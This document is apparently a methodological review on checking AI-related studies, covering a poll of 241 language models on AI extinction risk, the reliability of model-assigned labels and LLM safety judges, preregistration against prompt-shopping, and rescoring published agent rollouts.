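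On 6 November 2026, a script sent this question to models from 33 developers through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. Each model had to give a probability and a 90% interval, choose the most likely of four causes, and briefly explain its answer. Many models let users set how much the model reasons before answering, so Kauk ran each model five times at every available setting. The 3,330 calls cost about $35.

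| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of estimates | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation, in percentage points | 4.6 | 23.0 |

The models' median probability is twice the researchers', but the models' mean is lower because some researchers gave very high probabilities. The researchers answered three years earlier, and only 15% of those who received the survey took part.

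The models chose loss of control over AI as the main cause in 88% of answers. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model costing $0.03 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models read) to 13.2% for one costing $16.

Kauk cautions that these answers are not independent judgments. They probably reflect the models' training data, including published expert polls, and developers' alignment choices. Agreement among 241 models trained on much of the same text is therefore weak evidence about the risk.

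### What each file lets a checker do

Kauk's appendix prints the prompt and describes the other files, which are on the code-sharing site GitHub.

The exact prompt lets readers check that the models got the same question as the researchers, and the wording does match. But the prompt also lists the four causes, with examples such as bioterrorism and AI systems that seek power, and seeing this list before answering could raise the models' estimates. The entry for loss of control begins with "the inherent difficulty in controlling agents far more intelligent than humans", which may have made the models favour that cause. The appendix also mentions a pilot run with an earlier prompt. Kauk did not analyse that run, and the appendix doesn't include the earlier prompt, so readers can't tell what changed or whether the pilot gave different estimates.

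The model catalogue Kauk downloaded from OpenRouter had 452 entries. An automatic step removed 108 as duplicates or non-models, and the released table lists the other 344 with their developers, prices and release dates. Each release date is the day OpenRouter first listed the model, which may be later than its actual release. A checker could look up the actual dates and see whether newer models still agree more closely with one another, as Kauk found. The table omits the 108 removed entries, so a checker can't use it to tell whether they were removed correctly. The automatic step also missed four aliases that Kauk later removed by hand.

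The inclusion decisions are unusually well documented. Kauk read all 344 descriptions, included 249 models and excluded 95, and recorded a category and a reason for each decision. The largest groups of excluded models were 25 for coding, 14 for roleplay or creative writing, and 10 for generating images. Four more were excluded only because the account's privacy setting blocked them. The table flags close calls, so a checker can leave out the doubtful inclusions and recompute the median. A checker can't add the excluded models back, because the study never queried them, though the coding models could probably have answered the question.

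Six of the 249 models gave no valid answer, and Kauk dropped two more because their developers could not be assigned to a region. A checker could restore those two when calculating the median, which doesn't depend on region, but they would hardly change it.

Readers can use the raw replies to check the parsing. The script extracted each answer from JSON, a structured text format, and 419 of the 3,220 valid replies had other text around the JSON. Another 36 replies contained no usable JSON. Reading those 36 would show whether they were refusals, which would be more interesting than formatting errors.

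With the replies, readers can also better estimate how often models cited human opinion. Kauk found that 18% of explanations contained a word such as "survey", "expert" or "forecaster", but this count would miss an explanation that mentioned "commonly cited estimates" and include one that mentioned experts only to disagree with them. Even a careful reading would not show where the models' probabilities came from. Models were prompted to give the probability first and the explanation last, and they write their replies in order, so an explanation may merely justify a number already written. Some models may have worked out the number in their reasoning beforehand, but Kauk did not analyse that reasoning.

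The analysis data contain the average estimate for each model at each setting. A reader can use them to recompute the median with different weights. For example, a developer with 20 models counts 20 times in the published figure, but a reader could count each developer once. A reader can't determine from the data whether more capable models give higher estimates, because price is only a rough proxy for capability.

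Kauk also released the fitted statistical models, which help readers judge the weaker findings. AI models from Chinese developers gave higher estimates than American ones (P = 0.023), but a joint test of all the regional differences was less convincing (P = 0.069).

Finally, a checker can rerun the statistics with the analysis code, and the appendix gives the versions of the main software. A second person's review of the code would be useful because Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 helped with the coding and analysis, although Kauk checked its output. A checker can't tell from the code which analyses Kauk tried and abandoned. The appendix reports three alternative specifications, but the paper mentions no analysis plan written before the data came in.

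### Checking the reliability figure

Some checks need only the printed figures. One of these concerns the intraclass correlation (ICC), which measures how consistent repeated answers are. It is the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between the things being measured, here the combinations of model and reasoning setting:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

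The first variance is between combinations, and the second is between runs of the same combination. The ICC is 1 when every run of a combination gives the same answer, and 0 when knowing which model gave an answer doesn't help predict it.

Kauk reports an ICC of 0.54 for a single run. Averaging several runs cancels some of the random variation, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* runs:

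R_k = k × R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

With five runs and a single-run reliability of 0.54, this is

5 × 0.54 / (1 + 4 × 0.54) = 2.70 / 3.16 = 0.854.

The paper reports 0.85. Applying the same formula to the 95% interval for a single run, 0.46 to 0.62, gives 0.81 to 0.89, which also matches the paper's figures.

The match shows only that the arithmetic is right, because Kauk used the same formula. Checking the 0.54 requires the five separate answers for each combination. The analysis data contain only their averages, so this check depends on the raw replies.

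The formula is also useful for planning. Eight runs would have raised the reliability to 0.90, at a total cost of about $56.

It can also make the comparison with the researchers fairer. Each researcher answered once, while each model's figure is an average of several runs, which makes the models look more alike. If the reported reliability also holds for the default settings, the standard deviation of single answers would be about

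4.6 × √(0.854 / 0.54) = 5.8 percentage points.

That is still only a quarter of the researchers' 23.0, so averaging explains little of the models' agreement.

### Different wordings

Kauk used one English prompt, and repeated runs of one prompt can't show how much its wording matters. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven models on high-stakes advice. Describing the same odds as losses rather than gains changed the answers more than rerunning the same prompt did. The shift was about five times as large when the chance of a good outcome was 20% as when it was 80%. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger effect. Models picked the second option in 4.3% of responses to one version of a choice and 68.8% of responses to a logically equivalent version. Both studies concern choices or advice, so the effect on a probability estimate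 could be quite different.

People's estimates of this risk also depend on the wording. Grace and colleagues gave each researcher one of three questions:

| Question asks about extinction or similar disempowerment | Researchers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| caused by human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| caused by future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

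The second question describes one way the outcome in the first could happen, so it should not have a higher probability. Yet its median is twice as high. Grace and colleagues also cite a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when the question included examples of low-probability events.

A replication could put all three questions to every model, in separate calls. It could also add several paraphrases, a version without the list of causes, and a version that gives examples of rare events and asks for odds. Five runs of each extra wording would cost about $35. Comparing a model's answers to the three original questions would show whether it gives a higher probability to the narrower event, which the human survey could test only by comparing groups of people. The analysis should compare variation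 between wordings with variation between runs. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) proposes a statistical test for surveys of simulated respondents, whose answers also vary between equivalent prompts.

### The companies that host the models

OpenRouter passes each call to a provider that hosts the requested model, and Kauk let OpenRouter choose which one. The answers came from 64 providers. For 181 of the 241 models, all the valid answers came from a single provider, so readers can't separate the model's effect from the provider's. Kauk also left the sampling settings at each provider's defaults, so the temperature may have differed between providers.

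The host can matter even when the model is the same. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models on six programs, keeping the prompts, weights and hardware the same. One model's score on a mathematics test differed by 16.6 percentage points between programs, although the gap was below six points in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and test. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that providers of the same named model also differ in speed, error handling and how much text they accept. The team, which works for a company that routes calls between providers, did not test whether the providers' answers were equally good.

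*Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a way to compare a provider's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. A checker collects many replies from each, measures the distance between the two sets, and tests whether it is larger than expected by chance. The study applied this test to 31 services from nine providers.

To study Kauk's question, a team could run some of the 119 open-weight models on its own computers and send the same prompt to each provider. The reliability figures imply that a model's answers vary between runs with a standard deviation of about four percentage points, so the team would need roughly 60 runs per provider to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference. At about one cent per call, that costs about 60 cents per provider for each model, plus the team's own computing. For closed models, the team could only compare providers with one another,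 because it would have no trusted copy.

### Models that disappear

Some of the 241 models will soon be unavailable. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, examined 8,931 mentions of models in the abstracts of biomedical papers. For 42% of the mentions, the developer had retired the model by publication or was due to retire it within two years. They give 11 December 2026 as the retirement date for OpenAI's GPT-5, 25 days after the date on Kauk's paper. They note that a provider can also change a model without changing its name.

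The raw replies preserve what a retired model answered in November 2026, but nobody can ask it a follow-up question. Angermeir and colleagues advise researchers to plan for models being withdrawn when they design a study, for example by including open models. About half the models in Kauk's sample are open. A team could archive the weights and software for some of these and use those models as a fixed comparison group.

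Kauk suggests repeating the measurement as new models appear. A second round should include as many of the original models as possible. If the median rose from 10% to 13%, comparing the results for models in both rounds would show whether the new models had caused the rise or something else had, such as new default settings. The archived models would help to separate those explanations because their weights and settings would stay the same.

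### Published surveys in the training data

The hardest problem is that the models' training data may include the survey answers. Excluding models by age wouldn't solve this, because Grace and colleagues also asked researchers the first two questions in 2022 and got the same medians, 5% and 10%. Even the earliest model in Kauk's sample, which OpenRouter listed in May 2023, could have been trained on discussions of that survey.

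Kauk proposes testing whether the estimates persist when developers withhold published estimates from training. In the cleanest version, developers would train two models on the same text, but omit every page about surveys and forecasts of AI risk from one model's copy. If both models still gave about 10%, the surveys would be an unlikely explanation. Training the models would be expensive, and small models may give estimates too erratic to compare. Finding every page that repeats a survey result would also be difficult.

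A cheaper test would take an open-weight model and further train two copies of it on invented news reports about a survey of AI researchers. The survey's median estimate would be 1% in the reports for one copy and 40% in those for the other. If the copies' own estimates moved towards those figures, the test would show that surveys can influence the answers, though not how much the real surveys had. If the estimates didn't move, that would be evidence against the idea that models simply repeat what they read.

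### What a similar study should release

The list below is based on what readers can check with Kauk's files and what is missing from them. An item is low effort if the team already has it or can produce it within about an hour.

| Item | In Kauk's release | Cheap? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt, including any parts that change between calls | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier prompts and the replies to them | Pilot mentioned but not analysed | Yes |
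| Full dated catalogue, including automatic removals | 344 of 452 entries described | Yes |
| Inclusion decisions with reasons and close calls | Yes | Yes, if written while coding |
| A second person's decisions on a sample | Not reported | No, takes several hours |
| Every raw reply, including failures | Raw replies listed | Yes |
| Log of each call: time, provider, model version, settings, order of options | Provider totals reported | Yes, but only during the run |
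| Data for each run as well as averages | Averages in the tables, runs in the raw replies | Yes |
| Analysis code and software versions | Yes | Yes |
| Test of the code on a clean computer | Not reported | No, may take a day |
| Human comparison data, or a link to them | Link given | Yes |
| Results for at least one other wording | No | Yes, about $35 here |
| Dated check of which models still answer | Not reported | Yes |
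| Archived open-weight models with their software | Open-weight models included, through hosts | No, needs storage and hardware |
| Fixed copy with a permanent identifier and licence | GitHub address given | Yes |

Several of the gaps would therefore take little work to fill. The log is the most urgent because a team can't reconstruct it later. For instance, Kauk randomised the order of the four causes in every call, and unless the files record each order, a checker can't test whether models favoured the first one. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) recommends that conferences require the basic run details for every commercial model and at least one open model for comparison.

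The check on availability comes from *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), a study of how consistently models describe the structure of a prompt. In August 2026, its team tried to query all 15 models named in the study and found that ten no longer answered. The team published the script and a table of results so anyone can repeat the check. It also audited seven of its own claims and assumptions. Only one remained strongly supported, and the team found the problems with the others without any new data.

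## Experiments on labels assigned by language models

Many AI-generated risk studies use a language model both to write the scenarios and to label them. A team can publish every reply and still reach a conclusion that another model's labels would have reversed. Several teams have measured how often this happens, usually by taking published studies in which people labelled texts, having models label the same texts, and rerunning the analysis.

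### How often a model's labels change the conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) replicated 37 labelling tasks from 21 social-science datasets. They use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion, deliberately or accidentally, because of the choice of model, prompt or settings.

Eighteen models, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-4o, labelled the texts using five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. The team tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing how often a label appears in two groups of texts. One was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The team tested each hypothesis with the human labels and again with a model's labels, and treated the human result as correct.

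| Labels from | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (smallest model) | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Random choice | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three columns, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect. GPT-4o's risk would be about 26% if none of a team's hypotheses were true and 36% if all of them were. The smallest model's overall risk is barely lower than that of random labels.

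The risk also varied by task, from as low as 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology with some models. Even when a model correctly found an effect, its estimate of the effect's size was off by 41% to 77% on average. This error matters for risk studies because their headline results are often percentages.

Language models' labels sometimes led to wrong conclusions even when they agreed closely with people's labels. On one task, Baumann and colleagues found cases with an F1 score of 93% in which half the conclusions were wrong. They also reviewed 93 papers on labelling with language models. Of these, 85 recommended it, at least under some conditions, and 48 of those 85 ignored validation.

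Someone who wants a particular result can usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68.3% of the real effects, at least one combination produced a significant effect in the opposite direction. The first figure is less surprising given that each task had at least 90 combinations. If each of 90 combinations had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 99%. The error rates in the table are better evidence of how often an honest team would get a wrong result after making one reasonable choice of model and prompt.

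Baumann and colleagues also report that the type of prompt accounts for less than 1% of the explained variance in errors. Wording may still matter, because their statistical model explains only 15% of the variance and records whether a prompt was detailed and whether it included examples, not its exact wording.

### Is the human answer the right one?

The blog post *Language Model Hacking* accepts that conclusions vary widely with the choice of model but questions how the experiment counts errors. Human labels vary in quality, and a strong model may sometimes be more reliable than the students or crowdworkers who did the original labelling. Some of the "errors" could therefore be cases where the model corrected a mistaken human label.

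The post also objects to the hypotheses, about half of which came from automatic splits, such as texts that contain a certain word and texts that don't. Most groups of texts probably differ a little, so a non-significant result from human labels may only mean that there were too few texts to detect the difference. If a model's labels then show a significant difference, the experiment counts it as a false positive even though it may be real.

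A random split avoids this problem. Labels can't depend on which half a text falls into, so a significant difference should appear about 5% of the time, however bad the labels are. Baumann and colleagues included a random split among their hypotheses, but the post argues that they used it too little. GPT-4o's 26% must come mostly from splits where the texts differ. For example, the model may apply an economic label too readily when the word "economy" appears. That would be an error, but the published average doesn't separate such errors from weak effects that the human labels missed.

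Another disputed finding is that human agreement doesn't predict the risk of LLM hacking. Baumann and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like Cohen's kappa and works with any number of raters. The post questions the many tasks with a perfect alpha of 1 and suggests that the raters may have discussed their answers first. According to the paper, the team removed texts on which raters disagreed, which is a simpler explanation. With so little disagreement left, the experiment could hardly show whether disagreement affects the risk. A risk study that did the same would lose many of its most contested scenarios.

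The models are also old, so 31% may be too high for a team choosing a model today. Larger models did better, although the gain shrank with size. Increasing Llama models from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters reduced the risk by 13.6 percentage points, and going from 8 billion to 70 billion reduced it by another 5.

### Errors that favour one group

Yang and Wang (2026) use a simulation in *Benchmark Illusion* to show that accurate labels can give a bad answer. They created 10,000 patient records in which a new drug raises the chance of an adverse reaction, with a true effect of 1.0 on their regression's scale. Three simulated labellers then marked which records mention a reaction.

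| Errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of labels flipped at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions in patients on the new drug and 1% in the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions in patients on the new drug and 30% in the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate labeller produced the estimate closest to the true value. Random errors weakened the estimate, while errors concentrated in one group made it far too high or far too low. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) also distinguishes random from systematic error. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even labels with 95% accuracy can bias a result by an arbitrary amount if the errors are related to what the researcher is studying.

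Yang and Wang then relabelled the data from two published studies with eight open-weight models, which is the closest thing to a 2026 replication of the LLM hacking experiment. One study was a randomised trial of a reading programme with 5,494 young pupils. On essays about social studies, human graders' scores gave an effect of 0.44, while the models' scores gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35. All eight models' scores showed a benefit, but the largest estimate was 84% above the smallest. Averaging the estimates wouldn't have recovered the human figure, because all of them were below it.

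The model whose scores correlated best with the graders' (0.73) showed only a modest effect. The model with the largest effect, and so the closest to the human result, had a correlation of 0.65. A team that chose its model by correlation would have picked one that matched the human result less closely.

The other study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it blames them for bad news. Human labels indicated that it does, but labels from two of the eight models gave the opposite result. Pairs of labellers disagreed on 29% to 66% of the news items. This study is probably the better guide to risk labels, because deciding whether a news item credits an official requires interpretation, as does deciding whether a scenario describes loss of control.

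### LLM judges in safety evaluations

Safety evaluations often use an LLM judge to decide whether a model's reply is harmful. Harmful replies are usually rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can greatly change the result. Suppose two models, A and B, each give 1,000 replies, 40 of them harmful.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies that the judge catches | 36 | 36 |
| Harmless replies that the judge flags | 48 | 9 |
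| Total flagged | 84 | 45 |
| Judge's agreement with people | 94.8% | 98.7% |

The judge's labels match people's on at least about 95% of replies, yet they make model A look almost twice as harmful as model B when the two are equally harmful. This could happen if model A explains its refusals at length and the judge wrongly labels some of the explanations as help. A paper would have to report false positives and misses separately for each model to reveal the problem.

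*LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) tested how well models label comments about computer security from experiments with people. It compared the models' labels with human ones on precision, recall, accuracy and kappa. It concluded that, even with the best prompt, researchers can't reliably assume a model can replace a human annotator. Safety evaluations need similar specialist judgement, and a model that labels tweets well may still misjudge whether instructions would work in an attack.

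A judge can also provide a second opinion. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of detectors that use a model's internal activity to spot risky requests, people assigned the final harmfulness labels. A judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then labelled requests without access to the human labels or the study's results, and the team used its answers to check how much disagreement over labels affected the findings. Each request went to the judge in a new conversation so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. The team admits that it recorded only the model's general name, without a dated version.

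This arrangement avoids the main weakness of comparing a judge with people who have already seen its answer, but it can't show whether the judge or the people are right when they disagree. Someone has to read the disputed items to decide that, so the file to release is the list of items with both labels.

### Preregistering a study for a future model

Preregistration, in which researchers record their plan before collecting data, protects less well against LLM hacking than against ordinary selective reporting. A team can try ten prompts on an existing model, register the one that gave the best result, and run it again. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes running the registered study on a model that doesn't exist yet. The team registers the prompt, the settings, the rules for invalid replies and a precise definition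 of which future models qualify, and must then use the first qualifying model released.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers, using 20 models and 11 combinations of prompt and settings. In one task, models labelled each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. Presumably none were by AI, since they predate public chatbots. The other task used 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days, in which the later day was lower in calories about half the time. A result counted as false if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or chose the later day at least 53% of the time. The next model didn't repeat the false result in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries.

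The reviews are the better evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of them as AI when it received them one at a time, but 11% to 13% in batches of ten. A researcher could have reported the larger figure as a discovery. The next models to give valid answers in the same batch format labelled none of the reviews as AI. False results also became rarer, and the last five models, released in April and May 2026, never labelled more than about 2% of the reviews as AI.

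The diary results are hard to distinguish from chance. A model guessing at random on the 100 pairs would choose the later day at least 53 times in 31% of attempts. A second model guessing at random would then fail to repeat the result 69% of the time, close to the reported 73%. Thomas and colleagues note that a conventional significance test would require choosing the later day in 59% of pairs. Only two of the 184 valid combinations reached that level, whereas random guessing would have produced about eight.

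For a plan registered on a random day in the study period, the average wait for the next qualifying model would have been only 14.5 days. However, AI developers could get around the rule by testing their own models before release. The rule also doesn't make the next model's labels more accurate. A prompt with a bad definition of "loss of control" could cause every future model to make the same labeling errors.

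Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc point out in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) that companies retire the models researchers use as annotators, so the team would still need to archive the raw labels.

### A field case with 6,893 labelled articles

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini for nearly every step of a study on how organisations respond to AI incidents. They started with 9,705 news articles from three incident databases. The model extracted the responses from each article, drafted categories from batches of 2,000 incidents, and later assigned up to five labels to each article. The team compared the draft categories with MIT's taxonomy of risk mitigations and manually added what was missing. The final taxonomy has 32 subcategories, nine of them new, and the model assigned 23,994 labels to 6,893 articles.

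The paper's headline figure is a 67% expansion of the taxonomy, calculated by dividing the 9,629 labels in new subcategories by the 14,365 in old ones. The number of subcategories rose by 39%, from 23 to 32. The 67% figure therefore depends on how readily the model assigned the new labels, so the model's accuracy matters more than it would if the paper only listed the categories.

To check the labels, the authors read 300 randomly selected articles. They revised the prompt several times, reading a random 5% of the dataset after each revision, until they were satisfied. They counted a label as accurate if they agreed among themselves that the article should have it.

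This check can detect common and obvious mistakes. A 5% sample contains about 345 articles, so an error that affects one article in 20 would appear about 17 times. If a type of error never appeared in the sample, the Wilson upper limit on its rate would be 1.1%, or about 76 articles in the whole set. The check would also catch replies in the wrong format, or a label that the model had clearly misunderstood.

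It is much weaker at finding these problems:

- Labels that the model should have assigned but didn't. Reviewers who start from a list of proposed labels can easily approve them all without asking what is missing.
- Responses that the model failed to extract. The review covered classified articles, so it didn't include the roughly 2,800 from which the model had extracted nothing.
- Errors in rare subcategories. One that applies to 1% of articles would appear only three or four times in the sample.
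- Definitions that outsiders would reject. One new category covers companies that deny responsibility. The authors can agree perfectly on which articles belong there, while another researcher might say that denial isn't a way of reducing risk at all.

Popchanovska and colleagues also report that the share of labels in each category changed by only 1% to 3% when they changed the prompt. This suggests that the totals are stable, but it is weak evidence that individual articles kept their labels. For example, one prompt could assign a label to articles 1 to 300 and another could assign it to articles 151 to 450. The totals would be identical, but the two sets would share only half their articles.

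The team has put its code and data on GitHub, so two outsiders could independently label a sample of the articles. This is the stronger test suggested earlier for the MIT repository. In *An AI-Powered Research Assistant in the Lab*, Carmona-Díaz, Jiménez-Leal and colleagues (2025) include such a stage in their guide to building taxonomies with a model, with researchers testing the taxonomy and examining disagreements between coders before they apply it to the full dataset.

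### Correcting a count with reference labels

Independent human labels can do more than show that a model makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses them to correct the model's total. The team lets the model label everything, has people label a random sample, and subtracts the model's average error in the sample from its overall average:

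corrected share = model's share in the full set − (model's share in the sample − people's share in the sample)

In an invented example, a model marks 30% of 1,000 scenarios as loss of control. People and the model then label a separate random sample of 100 scenarios from the same source. The model marks ten scenarios that people don't (false positives) and misses two that people mark (false negatives). It therefore overcounts by 10 − 2 = 8 scenarios in 100, so the corrected share is 30% − 8% = 22%.

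The uncertainty has two parts. The model's 1,000 labels have a variance of 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. Its error is +1 for ten scenarios in the sample, −1 for two and 0 for the rest, so the variance of the error is 0.12 − 0.08² = 0.1136. The standard error is

√(0.21 / 1,000 + 0.1136 / 100) = 0.0367,

and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 7.2 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 15% to 29%.

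Without the correction, the team would have reported 30%, with an interval from 27% to 33% that excludes the corrected estimate of 22%. The interval is narrow because it reflects only chance in which scenarios the model wrote, not errors in the labels. Labelling 100,000 more scenarios with the same model would make the interval narrower still, but it would remain centred near 30%.

The correction adds less information than one might expect. Suppose the model marked 30 of the 100 sampled scenarios and people marked 22. The human labels alone would also give an estimate of 22%, with a margin of 8.1 points. Adding the 1,000 model labels narrows the margin to 7.2 points, about as much as 27 more human labels would. If the model had made 20 false positives and 12 false negatives, the estimate would still be 22%, but the margin would grow to 11.3 points, so the team would do better to use the human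 labels alone.

This arithmetic may help explain a result that the blog post calls surprising. Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using human labels to reduce errors, and human labels alone often worked best. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false-positive rate was around 10%. Mixing human and model labels without a correction gave 30% to 38%. Correction methods related to prediction-powered inference brought false positives close to the intended 5%, but they missed real effects more often than the uncorrected mix did, by up to 60 percentage points. *Language Model Hacking* notes that, in theory, a correction should tend to improve on human labels alone. But the gain depends on how closely the model's labels follow the human ones, and for many of these tasks they didn't follow closely. One of the methods, confidence-driven inference, also estimates how much weight to give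 the model's labels, which limits the damage from a poor model.

The team must choose the human-labelled sample at random, or at least know each item's chance of selection and adjust for it. If people label only the scenarios that confused the model, the team will overestimate the model's error rate. One overall correction does not fix a comparison between groups, because the model may make different mistakes in each. To compare hospitals with banks, for example, the team needs enough human labels from both.

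Random samples can also miss rare categories. Societal risks made up 0.4% of the scenarios in La Malfa and colleagues' collection, so a random sample of 100 would have a 67% chance of containing none. Thomas and colleagues add that corrections don't stop a researcher from trying many prompts and reporting the most convenient result.

Two free software packages, ppi_py and dsl, make the calculation easy, and the *Methodological Guide* demonstrates both. To repeat the calculation, a reader needs the model's label for every item, the human labels for the sample, and the rule for drawing the sample. Baumann and colleagues advise researchers to release both model and human labels with the analysis code.

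### Why each rater's labels matter

The corrected estimate is only as accurate as the human labels behind it, and people disagree about risk. In the example above, the 22% might come from a rater who counts a scenario as loss of control only if nobody can switch the agent off. Another rater might also count scenarios where people could stop the agent but don't notice in time. If this rater finds five false positives and five false negatives in the same sample, the errors cancel out and the corrected share is 30%. If the team publishes only one final label per scenario, readers won't learn that the estimate depends on an unresolved definition.

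Majority votes lose information in a similar way. Here 40 invented raters judge two chatbot replies.

| | Younger raters who say "unsafe" | Older raters who say "unsafe" | Total | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply X | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 16 of 40 | Safe |
| Reply Y | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 16 of 40 | Safe |

Both replies have the same majority vote and the same total. But most older raters consider reply X unsafe, which a company selling the chatbot to pensioners would want to know. Reply Y divides both groups equally, perhaps because the instructions are vague.

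Aroyo and colleagues released the DICES dataset (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) in 2023. It contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations from large groups of people, with each person's answers listed alongside details such as age group, gender and ethnicity. In one part, more than 100 people rated the same 350 conversations. Readers can try different rules for combining the votes, such as treating a conversation as unsafe if a quarter of any group objects.

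Some disagreement between raters is error, such as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button. Readers can spot a careless rater only if they can see that person's answers across many items, although publishing a mistaken answer beside a careful one might suggest that both deserve equal weight. Readers can also calculate the majority vote from the individual labels, but not the reverse.

Privacy is a more serious objection. Two genders, five age bands, five ethnic groups and three levels of education make 150 possible combinations, so many people in a pool of 100 raters would be the only one with their combination. A colleague who knew that someone had taken part could find their row and read their opinions on sexual content, religion or politics. The risk is greater in workplace studies. La Malfa and colleagues had four or five workers per job, and an employer might recognise the one who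 said an agent would make dangerous mistakes.

Raters in such a small group can be identified even if random codes replace their names, so teams can publish each rater's labels without any personal details. Those labels are enough to calculate kappa or test another voting rule. If the comparison between groups matters, teams can use two broad age bands instead of five and publish separate totals only for groups above a minimum size. They can also give each rater a new code for every batch of items, although readers then can't check whether a rater was consistent across batches. Free-text comments need separate review because raters often mention their employer or their own experience.

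Raters should know before they start that their labels may be released. A consent form can let them choose whether their labels are public, visible only to approved researchers, or included only in the totals. People who choose the last option may differ from the rest, so the team should report how many did and whether leaving out their individual labels changes the result.

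## Rescoring published outputs and rerunning AI-led research

Labels from a different model can reverse a study's conclusion, and so can different rules for turning labels into a score. Those rules determine how to score a run that crashed, a reply the script couldn't parse, or a correct answer in the wrong format. To test how much the rules matter, a checker needs to apply different ones to the same outputs, such as the raw replies in Kauk's release.

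The need for released data is greatest for AI agents. One attempt at a task can involve hundreds of messages and tool calls, yet teams often publish only the success rate. Agents also now carry out whole research projects, so outsiders have to judge work that no person did step by step.

### What a rollout card records

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) proposes a standard way to publish rollouts. A rollout is the record of one attempt by an agent at one task, covering what the agent observed and wrote, which tools it called, what they returned, how long each step took and how the attempt ended. A rollout card packages these records with the reporting rules used to turn them into a score. Each rule comes with a "drops manifest", a list of what the rule read, filtered out or merged. If the publishing team withholds part of a record, the card states what is missing and why.

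Suppose the booking study's team tests its agent on 100 calls and reports that it handled 90% correctly. The card might show that ten calls crashed and the script left them out, so the 90% comes from 81 correct calls out of the other 90. Counting the crashes as failures would lower the score to 81%. An exclusion log would also list the ten calls, but a drops manifest links them to the score they affected.

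Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models. None shows the number of failed or skipped runs beside the headline score. One repository handles failures in two ways, so it counts twice. Of the resulting 51 entries, 31 drop failures without a visible count, 11 include them in the score, and nine record them somewhere less prominent.

They also found 37 cases in which two programs or conventions give different results for comparable work. In one case, a language model scored 63.7 on a general knowledge test with one evaluation program and 48.8 with another. The programs used different prompts as well as different ways of extracting answers, so the scoring rule may explain only part of the gap.

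### The same outputs under different rules

For a cleaner test, Masters and colleagues took outputs that other teams had published and changed only the scoring.

| Benchmark | Outputs held fixed | What changed | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | Model answers | Program that runs or extracts the answers | 0.6 |
| GPQA (science questions) | Model answers | Program that runs or extracts the answers | 1.0 |
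| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Repairs by two agents | Missing repairs count as failures or are left out | 2.3, in the gap between the agents |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 5,064 answers | Fixed rules or an LLM judge | 4.2 |
| τ-bench (tasks using tools) | Tool calls | Check the final database or the calls themselves | 16.9 |
| MLE-Bench (data-science contests) | Contest entries | Pass means above the median or a gold medal | 20.9 |

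On MLE-Bench, 34.2% of entries beat the median and 13.3% would have won gold. This is the largest difference but the least surprising, because the two figures measure different things. A reader who knows which measure the paper used won't be misled.

The τ-bench result is more worrying because both rules are meant to show whether the agent did its job. An agent might make the right change to a customer's order through an unexpected series of calls. It would then pass a check of the final database but fail a check of the calls. The choice of rule reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

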